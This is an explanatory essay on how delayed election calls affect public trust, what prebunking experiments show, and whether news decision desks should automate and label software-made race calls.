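Waiting for polls to close usually delays a call by a few hours. A close race can take days to call, and there is fairly strong evidence that such long waits damage trust.

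For *Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust* (2024), Lockhart, Gaudette and colleagues surveyed nearly 10,000 Americans in spring 2023 about Arizona's 2022 election for governor. They first showed a random half of respondents a 40-second video from Arizona's secretary of state explaining why accurate results take time. They then told everyone that the Democrat had won, and told a random half of all respondents that news agencies had not called the race until six days after Election Day.

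| Share who trusted Arizona's results "some" or "a lot" | Not told about the delay | Told about the delay |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 66.7% | 60.2% |
| Video first | 69.1% | 64.1% |

Without the video, learning about the delay cut trust by 6.5 points, although nobody had mentioned fraud. Trust fell by 9.6 points among Republicans and 3.6 among Democrats. The most likely reason is that Republicans had heard more claims of fraud from their own party's leaders, so a delay was more likely to remind them of those claims.

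People who saw the video and learned of the delay were still 2.6 points less trusting than people who did neither, so the abstract's claim that the video "more than makes up" for the loss of trust is too strong. The delay also lowered trust by five points among people who had watched the video. The video seems to have raised trust generally instead of making people resistant to news of a delay. Even so, recovering about 60% of the loss is a good result for a 40-second video.

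Most respondents in the experiment lived outside Arizona, and they answered months after the election, immediately after receiving the information. Someone who has spent six days watching a count while a candidate alleges fraud may react more strongly than they did, or may already have heard a good explanation.

These results give a decision desk reason to treat delay as harmful, but not to call races on weaker evidence. Arizona's race took six days to call because it was close and many ballots arrived late, and software would have had to wait for the same ballots. Automating calls in lopsided races saves minutes or hours in contests that few people find suspicious. It may help trust mainly by giving staff more time to explain the slow races.

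Lockhart and colleagues did not test a wrong call, but their design could easily be adapted to do so by telling some people that news agencies had named a winner and then withdrawn the call. If this lowered trust by 13 points, a retraction would do about twice as much harm to trust as a six-day delay, which lowered it by 6.5 points. A desk could use that figure when setting its confidence threshold, but it would also have to account for other harms, such as a mistaken concession.

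### Leads that shrink or change hands

A changing lead gives people something more specific to suspect. In the imagined governor's race, the Democrat's lead fell from 20 points to just under six in three hours because the state counted mail ballots first, but a viewer who saw only the two totals might think somebody had added votes for the Republican. PBS News' *When will we know 2026 midterm election results?* (2026) lists false claims from past elections that late-night "ballot dumps" or "suitcases" of ballots were signs of fraud.

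The Arizona experiment didn't show people a changing lead, so its 6.5-point effect may not hold when the lead changes. The effect could be larger, because a reversal gives the candidate who appeared to be winning a reason to complain, or smaller if people expected the change.

Newsrooms now try to create that expectation. When CBS News warned of fraud claims before the 2026 midterms, it also explained why some calls would take time. A desk could be more specific by publishing a notice at 8 p.m. on the governor's race, telling viewers that mail ballots would come first, that they favoured Democrats, and that the Democrat's lead would probably shrink after 9 p.m. Viewers could then check that prediction against the count.

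### What prebunking can achieve

Prebunking means giving people accurate information before they encounter a false claim. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tested it in the United States and Brazil. The prebunking articles described safeguards such as checks on mail ballots and the certification of voting machines. In the first two experiments, another group read mainly about allies of the losing president who had accepted the result. A control group read about unrelated subjects.

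| Experiment | People | Measure | Control | Prebunking | Losing side's allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, October–November 2022 | 3,772 | Joe Biden was the rightful winner in 2020 | 71.8% | 75.4% | 76.1% |
| Republicans in the same experiment | – | Same | 32.5% | 38.5% | 43.8% |
| Brazil, February 2023 | 2,949 | Confident in the 2022 election | 56.6% | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| US, January 2023 | 2,030 | Confident in the 2024 election | 84.5% | 85.5% or 86.4% | – |

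The last experiment tested whether prebunking needs a warning that politically motivated groups may try to mislead voters. Confidence was 85.5% without the warning and 86.4% with it, but on the full scale only the version without it produced a statistically significant gain. The two versions rarely differed significantly, so the result is weak evidence that warnings do harm and better evidence that they aren't necessary. Both versions reduced the share of people who believed false statements, from 19.5% to 12.3% with the warning and 10.6% without it. Among Republicans, the share fell from 41.3% to 24.4% with the warning and 19.7% without it.

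This suggests that a decision desk should explain which ballots remain and why they take time, without opening by attacking people who spread rumours. That is an inference, because Carey and colleagues tested facts about election security, not explanations of a slow count. Participants also had to stay on each page for at least ten seconds and answer a question about it, so someone glancing at a results page on a phone would probably absorb less.

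It isn't clear how long the benefits last. In the first experiment, most effects were no longer detectable in December and January, although prebunking still reduced some beliefs about fraud. Smaller samples may explain part of the change, since only 54% of the original participants remained by January. None of the later effects differed measurably from the original ones. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports longer-lasting gains, but in tests before the 2024 election, the benefit of official security videos was gone a week later. A desk should therefore repeat its explanation beside each uncalled race, where people will see it when they start to wonder.

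### Whether it matters that software made the call

The Arizona experiment attributed the call only to "news agencies", so it can't show whether people would trust a program less than an editor. The public has also had little chance to react to automated calls, because hardly any organisation has documented using them in contested races. The closest evidence comes from studies of AI-written news and of how people react when algorithms make mistakes.

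In experiments published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. People rated a headline as less accurate when it was labelled as AI-generated, whether or not it was true and whether or not AI had written it. The label reduced ratings about a third as much as labelling a headline false did, largely because people assumed that AI had written the whole thing without supervision.

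A similar label on a race call would probably lower trust a little. But officials confirm or contradict every call within weeks, whereas most people can't check a headline themselves, so a program with a long public record of correct calls might overcome the initial distrust.

Mistakes could quickly undo public trust in automated calls. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a person. If the same applies to race calls, one wrong automated call could damage trust in a desk more than the same mistake by an editor. It could also cast doubt on other calls made under the same rule that night. This is a reason to automate uncontested races first, since mistakes should be rarest there.

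Software lets outsiders check a call in a way that an editor can't. If a desk publishes its calling rule before the election and releases the data behind each call, outsiders can run the rule themselves and confirm that nobody chose the moment to help a candidate. A fixed rule also prevents viewers' reactions from influencing a call. Fox News' anchors wanted those reactions considered after the 2020 Arizona call. Carey and colleagues' results offer some indirect support, since facts about procedures increased confidence in elections and often had the most effect on people who began with false beliefs.

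Even when a program follows a fixed rule, somebody has to choose the threshold and the list of eligible races, and a losing candidate can accuse that person of bias. Brazil's electronic voting machines also follow fixed rules, yet Jair Bolsonaro repeatedly claimed without evidence that they were insecure. The machines don't produce paper records that voters can check, which made his claims harder to refute. Claims about a secret calling program would be hard to refute for the same reason. Publishing the rule without the data would help only slightly, because nobody could confirm that the desk had followed it.

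People can question a named editor, who can explain an unusual decision in a way that a fixed rule can't. How much this helps depends on whether sceptics find the editor credible. Carey and colleagues note that Republicans mostly regard fact-checkers as unfair, and many may feel the same about a network's decision desk. In their first experiment, statements by fellow Republicans raised acceptance of Biden's victory among Republicans by 11.3 points, nearly twice the gain from prebunking. A desk might therefore persuade more people by quoting an election official from the losing candidate's party than by putting its own editor on air.

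Disclosing that software made a call could lower trust at first, but concealing it is riskier. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found in 2025 that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, and less still when somebody else exposed it. A news organisation caught hiding automated calls would also give critics who already suspect it of secrecy a real example.

Labelling an automated call "Called by AI" would encourage readers to assume that nobody was supervising. A more accurate label would say that software made the call under the desk's published rules, name the editor responsible and link to the evidence. Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon found that listing the sources behind an AI-generated article largely removed the loss of trust caused by labelling it, so linking to the vote totals and the estimate of remaining ballots may do the same for a call. If a person approved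 the call, the label should say that instead.

A desk could test these labels before using them by showing people the same race call, randomly attributing it to software or an editor, and randomly including or omitting an explanation. If about 65% of people would normally trust the result, detecting a three-point difference with 80% probability would take roughly 4,000 people on each side of a comparison. Because each person counts towards both comparisons, the whole experiment would need about 8,000 people, fewer than took part in the Arizona study.
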